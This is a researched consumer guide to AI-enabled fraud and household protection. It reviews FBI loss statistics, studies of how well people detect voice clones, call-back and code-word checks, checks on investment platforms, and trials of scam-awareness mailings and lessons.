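# How households and communities can protect themselves against AI-enabled fraud and disruption

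## The four kinds of shock and what counts as protection

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now write fluent letters, keep up a conversation for weeks, imitate a particular person's voice and produce working computer code. Criminals and propagandists use these abilities, and some employers use them for work they once paid people to do. For households, the harm comes as one of four shocks: fraud; the loss of power, water, payments or phone service after a cyberattack; false information when a decision depends on it; or the loss of a job. Households, neighbours and local institutions can prepare for all four, but the preparations vary widely in cost and in how much is known about whether they work.

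Preparedness is what people arrange before a shock, such as supplies, savings, payment limits and agreements with relatives. Resilience is how little harm the shock does and how soon the household recovers. A measure counts as protection if it reduces harm, meaning that people lose less money, go fewer days without heat or medicine, make fewer decisions based on false reports, or can cover more months of rent. Spotting AI counts only if it leads to one of these results.

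### What AI changes

AI makes each attempt at fraud cheaper. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from the compounds in Southeast Asia that run romance-baiting scams. In these scams, a stranger builds an online friendship or romance over weeks, then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. In one division of about 300 staff in Myanmar, 87% of the workers only found targets and won their trust, largely by following scripts. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can take over that work, and the insiders described compounds that already use such models. The researchers also had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, both presented as human, though one was a language model. The volunteers trusted the model more, and compliance with its requests was 46%, compared with 18%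 for the human operator's. The sample was very small, and the study simulated the trust-building, not the theft.

AI also makes fraud more realistic and more personal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which listeners mistook a voice clone (synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person) for the real speaker 80% of the time. The report also reproduces a phishing email (a message that poses as trustworthy to get passwords or money) that a language model wrote from an AI-compiled profile of the target. The email opens with a compliment on the recipient's latest research paper.

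AI affects outages mainly by speeding up the attacks that cause them. Attackers need fewer hours of skilled labour to turn a software flaw into a working break-in. One AI developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had automated 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still called the overall effect on the number and severity of attacks uncertain, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn.

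False information has become cheaper to make and harder to tell from the real thing. Fact-checkers in the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) network published 1,722 articles in October 2025, and 210 of them (12%) dealt with AI-made content (EDMO, 2025). In December the count was 252 of 1,605, about 16% and a new record (EDMO, 2026). Fact-checkers choose what to check, so these figures don't measure AI's share of all falsehoods in circulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a far lower figure for social media, where AI-generated material made up around 1% of the content flagged as misleading. It gives the plausible explanation that distributing a story often costs more than producing it, and AI has mostly cut the cost of production.

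AI can cause job loss by changing the demand for labour. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites Bank of Korea research in which 268,000 of the 285,000 jobs that young Koreans lost between June 2022 and June 2026 were in industries highly exposed to AI. This pattern is consistent with an AI effect but does not prove one.

Most of the resulting harms are old. Americans reported $6.9 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Some of the most ruinous frauds still need no advanced technology. In 2025, about 725 complaints described couriers who came to collect cash or precious metals from people frightened by a fake official or technician. The losses totaled $311.8 million, or about $430,000 per complaint.

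A measure can work without anyone knowing whether AI played a part. A woman who hangs up on a frightening call and rings her son on his own number can find out whether it was him, even if she couldn't tell whether the voice was a clone, an actor or her son on a bad line. Stored water is as useful after a cyberattack as after a storm, and savings pay the rent whatever the reason for a redundancy. Advice that depends on noticing flaws in a fake will stop working sooner, because fakes are improving. The FBI still describes online job interviews in which the applicant uses a spoofed voice and the sound of speech, a cough or a sneeze does not quite match the person on camera. Automatic detectors also have limits. One study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that they did about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on the usual test sets.

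Cheap automation raises the risk of fraud even for a household with good habits. Someone who turns away 99 of every 100 fraudulent approaches can still expect to lose money to one, and those 100 approaches will arrive sooner when each costs the criminal almost nothing.

### Authorised and unauthorised fraud

In an authorised payment scam, usually called authorised push payment (APP) fraud in the UK, the criminal tricks the victim into making the payment. In unauthorised fraud, the criminal takes money or opens credit in the victim's name without the victim's approval.

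The FBI does not separate authorised from unauthorised fraud, but many of its categories are mainly one or the other. Investment and romance scams are mostly authorised, because victims usually send the money themselves. The same is true when people hand gold to a courier. A SIM swap, in which a criminal persuades a phone company to move the victim's number to another handset, enables unauthorised fraud. The FBI received 971 SIM swap complaints in 2025, with losses of $17.4 million. Account takeover was much larger, with about 4,700 complaints and losses of $359.7 million. It often starts with deception too, such as a caller posing as the bank's support staff to get a login code. If the criminal then makes the transfer, the fraud is unauthorised, even if the customer gave out the code willingly.

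Which defences can work depends on this distinction. A strong password doesn't stop a fraudster who persuades the account holder to log in and pay him. The distinction also often affects who bears the loss, because refund rules treat the two kinds of fraud differently. Persuasion accounts for a growing share of fraud dollars, the payments trade outlet PYMNTS reported in *Scams Gain 10 Percentage Points in Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026).

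### What the FBI counted in 2025

In 2025 the FBI began to mark complaints as AI-related. It marked 22,364 of 1,008,597 complaints, or about 2%. These accounted for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in total losses, or about 4%.

| FBI figures for 2025 | All complaints | AI-related | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Total losses | $20.877 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
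| Investment scams | $8.649 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.047 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2.135 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |

Investment scams make up 71% of the AI-related losses. The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of nearly $40,000, against $20,699 for all complaints, mostly because AI-related complaints include a larger share of investment scams. Without the investment cases, the averages are about $14,500 and $13,100. Complainants aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints and reported 39% of the losses.

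Scams that clone the voice of a grandchild in trouble are probably the AI fraud that families hear most about, but they account for very little of these totals. The FBI puts losses to "distress" scams at over $5 million and does not state that all of them involved AI. Even if all did, they would make up roughly 0.6% of the AI-related losses. Families that discuss fraud would do well to talk about investment offers too.

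All these counts are too low, because most victims never report. In *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), its testimony to Congress, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, cited a finding that 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Estimates that correct for underreporting are rough and vary widely. People over 60 reported about $2.4 billion in losses in 2024, but the FTC estimates that they actually lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on the method (Fox Business, *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*). The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) scales up the FBI's data to estimate 2025 losses of $148.2 billion from all online crime and $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. Both figures are about seven times the reported amounts,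 so the AI estimate relies on the FBI's 4% share without testing it.

Victims may also fail to notice AI. The FBI concludes that many do not realise how much AI was used, because AI-related investment losses were only $632 million, compared with more than $8 billion in all investment losses. That may be right, but the same gap would appear if people rather than AI still wrote most of the messages.

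The FBI calls a complaint AI-related if it contains a reference to AI, so the count depends on what complainants happen to write. One person may mention AI because a voice sounded synthetic, and another because the fraudster was selling a fictitious AI trading system, perhaps without using AI to do it. The FTC has pursued similar schemes, in which companies falsely promised to multiply people's earnings with AI. The FBI's breakdown by type of crime covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints. There is no AI-related count for earlier years, so the 2025 figures cannot show a trend.

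A substantial part of the fraud Americans report is related to AI, but nobody knows the true share. The most useful measures for a household are those that stop investment, support and impersonation fraud, whether or not it involves AI.

### A ladder of evidence

There is plenty of advice on all four shocks, but the research behind it ranges from large trials to none. The kinds of evidence below are ordered from strongest to weakest.

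| Evidence | What researchers observe | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Field trial that measures real losses | What happens to people who get the measure and to similar people, chosen by lot, who do not | Serious losses are rare, so a trial needs very many people; results may not hold in another country or year |
| Before-and-after evaluation | Losses before and after a bank, regulator or town adopts the measure | Something else may have changed at the same time |
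| Simulated task | Choices in a staged scam, a quiz or a drill | Participants may expect a trick and have little at stake |
| Survey of intention | What people say they would do | People answer calmly and then have to act under pressure |
| Untested expert advice | Nothing yet; the case for it is an argument | A sound argument can miss how people behave |

Before-and-after comparisons can mislead because losses also change for reasons unrelated to the protection being tested. Losses reported to the FBI rose 26% between 2024 and 2025. Suppose a bank introduced a warning that made its customers' losses 10% lower than they would otherwise have been. If those customers followed the national trend, their losses would still have risen by about 13%, and the warning would seem to have failed. A useless warning would likewise seem to work in a year when losses were falling anyway. Claims with no comparison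 group at all are weaker still. The FBI credits its Operation Level Up, which counters cryptocurrency investment scams, with reducing "potential losses" by more than $500 million since 2024, but any such figure depends on an assumption about how much more the victims would have lost.

Simulated tasks are more common than field trials because they are quicker and harm nobody, but research on persuasion shows how much they can differ from daily life. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, conversations with AI systems shifted people's beliefs about trivia answers by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 points for conversations with other people. Yet when AI companies investigated real influence campaigns that used their systems, they found little sign that people had shared the material widely. Outside the laboratory, a message has to reach its audience,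 compete with other messages, and overcome the reluctance of people who would suffer from a mistake.

The ladder ranks measures by how confident we can be that they work, not by how useful they are. We don't need a trial to know that a torch helps in a power cut. Free, harmless advice may be worth following on argument alone, but a paid subscription or a habit that has to last for years should have stronger evidence behind it.

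### Absolute and relative reduction

Suppose that 20 of every 100 people fall for a staged scam, and that after some training 15 of every 100 do. The absolute reduction is 5 percentage points, and the relative reduction is 25%, because 5 is a quarter of 20. Sellers of protection tend to prefer the larger number, but households also need to know their starting risk to decide what to do first. If a fraud takes money from 2 households in 1,000 each year, the same 25% reduction spares one household in 2,000 a year.

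A result can also sound better or worse depending on whether it is reported as a success rate or a failure rate. In a study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, warning labels raised viewers' accuracy at identifying AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%. The labels doubled the success rate, but they cut the failure rate from 89.3% to 78.4%, a relative reduction of only 12%, and most viewers still missed the fakes.

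## Checking who is really asking for money

When people get an urgent call asking for money, most start with the voice to work out who is asking. Imitating a particular person's voice used to take talent. It now takes a short recording and a cheap subscription, so the checks that still work don't depend on how the caller sounds.

### Why listening harder fails

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 US residents with a commercial service. In one test, 304 people heard pairs of clips and said whether both were the same person. When one clip was the real speaker and the other the clone, listeners said they were the same person about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the typical listener made that mistake only 11% of the time. In a second test, 300 people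 heard single clips and said whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%.

The people in the second test had some advantages over someone answering the phone. They knew that some voices were fake, had heard labelled examples and had no reason to panic. But the clips averaged about five seconds, and the voices belonged to strangers. People did somewhat better with longer, unscripted clips, and Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep the conversation going. That may make a fake voice easier to recognise, but it also gives a criminal more time to persuade the listener.

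The little evidence there is suggests that people struggle to spot clones even of voices they know. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) mentions an experiment in which listeners correctly recognised a clone of a university professor's voice in only 37% of cases, although they knew the professor. For *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), researchers cloned the voices of participants' friends and relatives and placed calls that seemed to come from those people's own numbers. The combination was highly persuasive, though only seven pairs of people took part.

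In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) at Queen Mary University of London made voice clones from about four minutes of recordings per speaker. Fifty listeners judged the clones to be human 58% of the time and the real speakers to be human 62% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. They also tested generic AI voices, which don't imitate a particular person, and people recognised those as artificial much more often. Someone who can spot the synthetic narrator of an online video may therefore be too confident about spotting a clone. However, the researchers had edited breaths and stumbles out of all the recordings, which removed cues that a real call might contain.

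In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) played recordings from the Queen Mary study to 172 people aged 18 to 30. The listeners correctly judged whether a voice was real or AI-generated 54% of the time, and their confidence did not predict whether they were right.

The largest study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), used an online game to collect 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players, who heard fakes from 138 systems. The players did better than the listeners in the other studies, but many of the fakes came from older or weaker systems. They were right 61% of the time with fakes from commercial services, which criminals can easily rent. Players improved from 67% to 71% with practice and then stopped improving, even though they saw the answer after every clip.

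| Study | Listeners | Fakes judged correctly | Real voices judged correctly | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 61% | 67% | 64% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 50 | 42% | 62% | 52% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones, repeat | 50 | 30% | 72% | 51% |
| Ivory and colleagues | 172 | 51% | 56% | 54% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 71% | 64% | 68% |

The worst result comes from the smallest study, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), which played 22 people the openings of 16 scam calls, half of them AI-generated. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time. They could also answer "unsure", which counted as wrong, so guessing at random among the three answers would score 33%, not 50%. The AI voices were generic, not cloned. The listeners' explanations are probably more informative than their score. Many took an "um", a pause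 or a stumble as proof that the speaker was human, but the researchers had written these into the scripts for both the human and the AI voices.

False alarms matter as much as missed fakes. In 2021, players of an earlier version of the game correctly identified 73% of real voices. By 2026 the figure had fallen to 64%, while their success with fakes had hardly changed, because players had become more suspicious of every voice. Suppose one in 100 urgent calls that seem to come from a relative uses a cloned voice, and a family judges calls as well as these players judged clips. The family would have a 71% chance of catching the clone, but it would also suspect about 36 of the 99 genuine callers. About 98% of its suspicions would be wrong, and few people would keep acting on them.

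### The Rush impostor experiment

Someone who could detect every cloned voice would still have to deal with human callers who lie. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) staged a fraud on 644 older people in the Chicago area, who did not know it was a test. The participants, whose average age was 86, belonged to a long-running study of ageing at Rush University. In late 2021 the researchers invented a government agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force. They posted two letters to each person, emailed those whose addresses they had, and had a live agent try each phone number twice. They claimed that someone had made suspicious changes to a file affecting the person's Social Security and Medicare benefits, and that the agency needed to check the details.

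| What people did | Number | Share of all 644 | Share of the 203 who spoke to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither answered the phone nor rang the agency | 441 | 68.5% | – |
| Spoke to the agent but were sceptical and gave nothing away | 97 | 15.1% | 48% |
| Went along with the agent | 106 | 16.4% | 52% |

Nearly three-quarters of the people who went along gave personal information, and close to 5% of all participants gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. The 68.5% may have been out or ignored the phone out of habit, rather than seen through the trick. About half of those who spoke to the agent went along.

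Of the 17 people who called the number printed in the letter and email, 12 (71%) complied, compared with 51% of those who only answered a call. The group is very small, and people who call in have already taken the letter seriously. Still, calling an official-looking number can feel like checking, even when the number belongs to the impostor, as it did here.

Yu and colleagues think the experiment understates the danger, because real criminals impersonate agencies that people have heard of. But it may also overstate the danger, because the agent never asked for money, and some people who will confirm an address would refuse to send a payment. Younger people fall for scams too. A Gallup survey that Arshad (2026) cites in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* found no difference between age groups in how many people had fallen for one.

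### The call-back, step by step

A call-back means ending the contact and reaching the supposed caller by a route already known to be theirs. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), an analysis of AI-assisted fraud, says the number must come from the recipient's own records, never from the call or message being checked. The FBI gave similar advice about AI-generated voice messages in 2025.

1. Hang up. "I'll ring you back" is enough, and there is no need to argue or explain.
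2. Find the number independently. For a relative, use the phone's contact list. For a bank, use the back of the card or an old statement. For a government office, type its web address by hand.
3. Dial that number, and ignore any number or link that the caller, letter or text supplied.
4. Ask an open question, such as "Did you just ring me?", and let the other person describe the problem.
5. If a relative doesn't answer, ring someone who is likely to know where they are, such as a partner, a flatmate, an employer or a school.
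6. Send no money and give out no login codes until someone reached in this way has confirmed the story.

Fraudsters can make a phone display almost any number, which is known as spoofing. For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues ran ten staged phone scams on 3,000 people at a university. A spoofed number significantly increased the share who gave away their Social Security number. Spoofing changes only what the receiving phone displays, so calling back on the bank's real number still reaches the bank, even when the incoming number looked right.

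In a kidnapping hoax in California in May 2026, a man rang Deborah Del Mastro, told her that a drug cartel had her 37-year-old daughter, and played what sounded like the daughter crying. According to Arshad, he ordered her not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her, and kept her following instructions for five hours while she wired $5,400 to Mexico. She discovered the fraud when she rang her daughter, who had been at work all along. Calling her daughter at the start would have saved the money, but a parent who believes that hanging up could get her child killed is unlikely to do it. It is more practical to stay on the line and have someone else ring the child, or to text the child from another device. It makes sense for families to agree on this beforehand, because the caller will try to isolate the person who picks up.

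### The code word

A code word is a secret that relatives agree on in advance and ask for when a call seems suspicious. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* recommends choosing it in person and memorising it. It should not be something a stranger could find on social media, such as the dog's name or a street where the family used to live. One of the magazine's editors proposed a question and answer that only her family would know, but they had to start again after a relative typed the answer into a group text.

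The person being asked for money asks for the family's code word, and the caller has to give it without hints. Nobody should say it first, complete it for a caller who "can't quite remember", or give it to a relative who rings to ask what it was. That last caller could be a scammer using a cloned voice to get the word for later use. Once anyone has said the word on a doubtful call, the family should choose another.

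Criminals already try to get victims to supply the details they need for an impersonation. *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults* reports that older people in Hong Kong described "guess who I am" calls, in which the caller says "uncle, uncle" and waits for the victim to say a name. An improvised question can expose such a caller. In LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues' *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025), a study based on focus groups with 37 residents of an independent-living facility, one woman described a caller who claimed to be her grandson. She told him she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up.

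Nobody appears to have tested code words in a trial, so they rank lowest on the ladder of evidence, as untested expert advice. The case for them is logical, since a voice model can copy how someone speaks but can't supply a secret that its operator doesn't know. Hany Farid, one of the researchers behind the 220 cloned voices, likes the idea because it is simple and hard to get around, "assuming the callers have the clarity of mind to remember to ask". A trial would need to test that assumption. The campaign site StaySafeOnline calls a safe word the "only foolproof line of defense", but no evidence supports that claim. Still, a code word is free and worth having, as long as the family doesn't rely on it alone.

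### How each check can fail

The call-back depends on the household having a genuine number and somebody answering it, while the code word fails if either person forgets it, an outsider learns it, or the person receiving the request isn't suspicious enough to ask for it. The call-back also works for banks, police forces and tradespeople, with whom nobody has a code word. It should therefore be the normal check, with the code word kept for when a relative can't be reached on their usual number.

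Stress can defeat either check, but it affects the code word more. A frightened grandmother has to notice that something is wrong, remember that a word exists, ask for it, and refuse to help a sobbing caller who doesn't know it. The real grandchild might also forget the word after an accident or an arrest, so a wrong answer should lead to a call-back rather than a flat refusal. As a precaution, Farid and his wife ask each other for the word every so often. How to make such habits last is a question for research on training.

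Some focus group participants pointed out that calling a relative doesn't help if the relative doesn't pick up. A grandchild on a flight may be unreachable for hours, and a criminal who follows the family on social media may know about the flight. The fifth step of the call-back is meant for this case. If nobody can confirm the story, the code word becomes the main evidence, and without it the safest course is to wait. Very few real emergencies require a wire transfer within the hour, and if the relative is supposedly at a hospital or police station, the family can call its public number.

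If a criminal has taken over a cousin's messaging account and uses it to ask for money, a reply in the same chat goes to the criminal, and a call through the app may too. The check has to use another route, normally an ordinary phone call. The criminal can also search the cousin's old messages, so a code word the family agreed on by text is no longer secret. In a SIM swap, the criminal also receives calls to the relative's real number, so an ordinary call-back doesn't reach the relative. SIM swaps are rare, however, and a wrong voice, a missing code word or a quick call to another member of the household would usually expose one.

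### Investment offers and online friends

Neither check helps against investment scams, the costliest kind of fraud in the FBI's figures. In most of them, nobody impersonates a relative. The victim sees an advert in which a deepfake of a well-known person recommends a trading platform, or gets to know a friendly stranger over several weeks. Calling the stranger back on his usual number reaches the same person. A video call proves little either. Arshad recounts that in 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out about $25.6 million after a video meeting with deepfakes of his chief financial officer and several colleagues. He had suspected a scam at first, but the familiar faces reassured him.

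In November 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said that investment scams involving AI had risen by almost 400% in a year and that victims lost £28,000 on average, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026). The rise means about five times as many scams, but households can't work out how likely such a scam is without the starting number. The FCA advises consumers to check that a firm is legitimate.

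Australia's regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), warned in the same month that AI was accelerating financial fraud (Tchetchenian, 2026, *ASIC says AI-fuelled fraud could have 'chilling effect' on consumers*). In June it had launched a tool for verifying websites (Martin, 2026, *Scam losses hit $248m in Q1 as ASIC targets imposter websites*). ASIC's *Alert* (2026), dated 23 November, also describes calls and emails from criminals posing as its staff, some of whom used a real employee's name and email footer. Anyone who wants to ask ASIC about a firm therefore has to type ASIC's web address by hand, just as they would look up a bank's number.

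The check takes a few minutes. Most regulators publish a register of the firms they license. The saver gets the firm's exact legal name and licence number, opens the register directly, and sees whether the licence is current and covers the product on offer. Fraudsters often copy the name and licence number of a genuine firm, so finding the entry proves only that a firm of that name exists. The saver should then contact the firm through the details on the register and ask whether the offer is theirs, which is the step people are most likely to skip. Regulators also publish lists of firms to avoid, but a firm's absence from these lists is weak evidence that it is genuine, because a new fraudulent platform can open long before anyone reports it.

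A register check also needs to cover the firm that ends up with the money. A scammer may tell the victim to buy cryptocurrency on a well-known, licensed exchange and then move it to a second platform, where the profits supposedly are. Checking only the exchange would miss the fraud, because the money disappears at the second platform. Registers can help rule out many frauds, but a licence doesn't make an investment a good one, and in some countries many genuine cryptocurrency businesses aren't on the registers.

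Many people test an investment platform by withdrawing a small sum. A successful withdrawal does not prove that the platform is legitimate, because a fraudster has good reason to pay if he hopes for a larger deposit. Suppose a saver deposits $2,000, sees the balance rise to $2,600 and withdraws $500. The criminal controls the displayed balance, and the $500 is part of the saver's own deposit. If the withdrawal persuades the saver to deposit another $50,000, the criminal receives a hundred times what he paid out.

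Suppose the saver thinks a platform is as likely to be honest as not, and that honest platforms pay small withdrawals 99% of the time while fraudulent ones pay them 80% of the time. A successful withdrawal then raises the chance that the platform is honest from 50% to only 55%. These figures are invented, but a successful withdrawal is weak evidence of honesty whenever both kinds of platform usually pay. A failed withdrawal is much stronger evidence of fraud, especially if the platform demands a "tax" or "fee" before it will release the money.

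Long online relationships are harder to check, because by the time money comes up the victim has weeks of evidence that the other person is kind and attentive. Some of that attention may now come from a language model. Checking whether the friend is a real person probably won't help, since the workers in scam compounds are real people too. An easier rule to apply is never to invest on the advice of someone known only online, however long the friendship has lasted, and to show any such offer to someone offline before sending anything. A bank's delay on a large payment can provide time for that conversation.

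### Call screening and scam alerts on phones

Phones and phone companies offer several kinds of protection for different parts of the problem. The oldest kind blocks numbers that other people have reported. *Fighting Voice Spam with a Virtual Assistant Prototype* (2020) says apps that do this tend to work poorly, because a caller who spoofs a new number each time never matches the list of reported numbers.

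Network authentication is meant to deal with spoofing. The phone company attaches a digital signature to a call to verify the number. But *BVI* (2026) points out that the signature covers only the number, not the organisation the caller claims to represent, so a criminal with a genuine number can still lie about working for the bank. Text messages have better protection in Australia, where providers must mark a sender name "Unverified" if it isn't on an official register. Voice calls have no equivalent, even though a live caller, unlike a text, can adapt a story to the victim's doubts. A tick beside a number should therefore never replace a call-back.

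Other features warn the user that a call is probably a scam. In *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*, Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues (2026) tested spoken warnings on blind and sighted people. The researchers made fake Social Security or interest-rate calls to participants, some of whom heard either a short warning or a longer one that described the type of scam. People heeded the warnings. This is good evidence that correct warnings are worth giving, but the researchers knew which calls were scams, so the study doesn't show how often a commercial phone would warn correctly.

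Like a suspicious family, an alert that listens for synthetic speech can raise mostly false alarms when cloned voices are rare. The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their game was right 94.5% of the time, far better than the players. If it did equally well on fake and real voices, and one call in 100 was a clone, about 85% of its alarms would still be false. Its accuracy also fell to about 84% on some newer kinds of synthetic speech, and detectors in general do worse on unfamiliar speech generators. Even a perfect detector would miss fraudsters who speak in their own voices, and it would flag honest businesses that use AI voices. Anyone comparing such products should look for an independent test that reports both the share of scam calls that set off an alert and the share of genuine calls that do.

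The simplest way to screen calls, without any AI, is to let unknown callers leave a message if the matter is important, as one resident in the focus groups does on a grandson's advice. A caller who reaches only voicemail can't argue, rush or frighten anyone, and the recipient can look up the number before replying. But other residents said that ignoring unknown callers had made them miss urgent medical notifications. Saving the numbers of the surgery, hospital and pharmacy as contacts prevents some of these misses, and listening to messages the same day catches most of the others.

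## Scam training, reminders and practice

A call-back works only if people remember to make it while a stranger is insisting that there is no time. Banks, police forces and charities try to prepare people for this with leaflets, videos and talks, but they seldom check whether the audience goes on to lose less money. In one American trial, researchers came close by counting how many people who had already sent money to fraudsters by post did so again.

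### The postal trial

The US Postal Inspection Service intercepts envelopes sent to addresses that fraudsters use and returns them unopened a few months later. The return addresses belong to people who have just tried to pay for something like a fake lottery prize or a psychic reading. In *Calling all fraud fighters!*, Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 2,253 of these addresses into three groups and watched for new envelopes from them over four months.

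*Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention* (Langton, Preble and colleagues, 2023), the trial's final report, describes what each group received. People in the control group got their own envelopes back with a "return to sender" sticker and no explanation. A second group also got a plain letter from the inspectors explaining that the envelope had been on its way to scammers and that the sender's name might now be on a list that criminals trade. The back of the letter showed the typical signs of a fake prize letter. The third group got the same letter and then, over about six weeks, a series of "Fraud Fighter" mailings, including a brochure asking for advice to pass on to others, a newsletter with other people's stories and a crossword, and a thank-you card.

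| Group | Addresses | Answered another scam | Share | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 766 | 219 | 28.6% | – | – |
| One letter | 763 | 200 | 26.2% | 2.4 points | 8.3% |
| Letter and repeated mailings | 724 | 170 | 23.5% | 5.1 points | 17.9% |

The repeated mailings reduced repeat victimisation by five percentage points (p = 0.029), though the data are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from under one point to nearly ten. At the five-point estimate, one fewer household answers a scam within four months for about every 20 that receive the series.

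The single letter may have had no effect. A standard test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.3, so chance alone would often produce a gap of at least 2.4 points. The difference between the full series and the single letter is also small enough to be due to chance, so it does not show that the series works better.

An earlier conference abstract reported a larger effect. *A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) gave relative reductions of 8.6% for one letter and 22.4% for repeated mailings. The final report gives 17.9% for repeated mailings, which is the right figure to use. The 22.4% seems to come from comparing numbers of people instead of rates. 170 is 22.4% less than 219, but the group with repeated mailings also had 42 fewer addresses. Langton and DeLiema's practice note for social workers, *The effectiveness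 of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign*, repeats the 22%.

The people who answered scams most often seem to have gained least from the mailings. About three-quarters of the addresses belonged to long-term victims, whose names inspectors had found in the customer databases of four fraud businesses. Among these victims, 17.7% of controls answered exactly one new scam, compared with 11.7% of those who got repeated mailings. The share who answered two or more was 13.9% in both groups. The mailings may have prevented occasional payments without changing the behavior of people who paid repeatedly, but the researchers did not set out to test this split and the numbers are small.

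The trial was also smaller and shorter than the researchers had hoped, which was 10,000 addresses and at least six months of monitoring. Mail fraud fell during the pandemic, and the inspectors struggled to keep a contractor in place to intercept the envelopes at New York's JFK Airport. The last mailing went out in early May 2023 and the monitoring stopped at the end of July, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted beyond that summer. The trial covered only paper mail, and the inspectors could count only the envelopes they caught.

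Even so, this is the strongest evidence that teaching people about scams changes what they do with their money. But the conditions were unusual, because people learned from the letter that they personally had just paid a criminal, which they couldn't learn from a leaflet in a library.

### Warnings to everyone

In September 2020 the Danish bank Spar Nord sent a message through its online bank, mainly to customers over 40, telling them to hang up and contact the bank if a caller asked for their login code or personal number. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) compared real fraud cases among customers above and below that age in the six months before and after the message. None of its statistical models showed that the message reduced fraud.

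The study included only 247 fraud victims, so it could have missed a modest benefit, and customers may not have noticed the message. But it measured actual fraud, which most studies in this field do not. Its result also agrees with *Human, institutional, political and technological factors involved in a public health approach* (Levi, 2025), which describes the evidence on anti-fraud advertising to the general public as weak or negative. Warnings that appear in a banking app just before someone pays are a different measure, with separate evidence.

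### How quickly a lesson fades

Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, tested short online lessons on 1,976 American adults from a nationally representative panel. A third watched a three-minute video about investment fraud, a third read the same material, and a third got no lesson. The lesson covered five sales techniques: promises of enormous returns, claims of expertise, claims that people like you have already invested, pressure to hurry, and small gifts that create a sense of obligation.

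Everyone then looked at two fraudulent offers adapted from real cases and one genuine offer from a large brokerage, and rated from 1 to 10 how likely they were to invest in each. Three months later, half of those who had been taught got the same lesson as a reminder, in the format they hadn't seen. After six months, 1,780 people rated a longer set of offers.

| Group | Fraudulent offers, straight after the lesson | Genuine offer, straight after the lesson | Fraudulent offers, six months later |
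|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Text only | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Video only | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Lesson and reminder | – | – | 5.2 |

The first lesson cut willingness to invest in the frauds by about 40%. Six months later, the effect was no longer measurable in people who had seen only one lesson. People who had also received the reminder were still 9.5% less willing than the control group, a difference of about a quarter of the original effect in points. Their interest in genuine investments had not fallen significantly, so they had not simply become wary of investing.

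Burke and colleagues did not test anyone three months after a single lesson, so the common summary of their result, that protection lasts at least three months with a reminder, needs some care. The reminder may have prolonged the first lesson's effect, or it may have acted as a second lesson, given only three months before the test. Either way, the advice for families is to repeat the lesson at least every three months.

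There are stronger reasons for caution. Participants stated what they would do with imaginary money, so the result is weak evidence about real losses. Even after six months and a reminder, people rated the fraudulent offers as more attractive than the genuine ones. Almost all of the reminder's benefit went to people with better financial knowledge. Among the third of participants who scored lowest on tests of reasoning and vocabulary, those who had only read the text worried less about losing money in the frauds than those who had had no lesson. Forwarding an article to a relative with similar difficulties may therefore do more harm than sending nothing.

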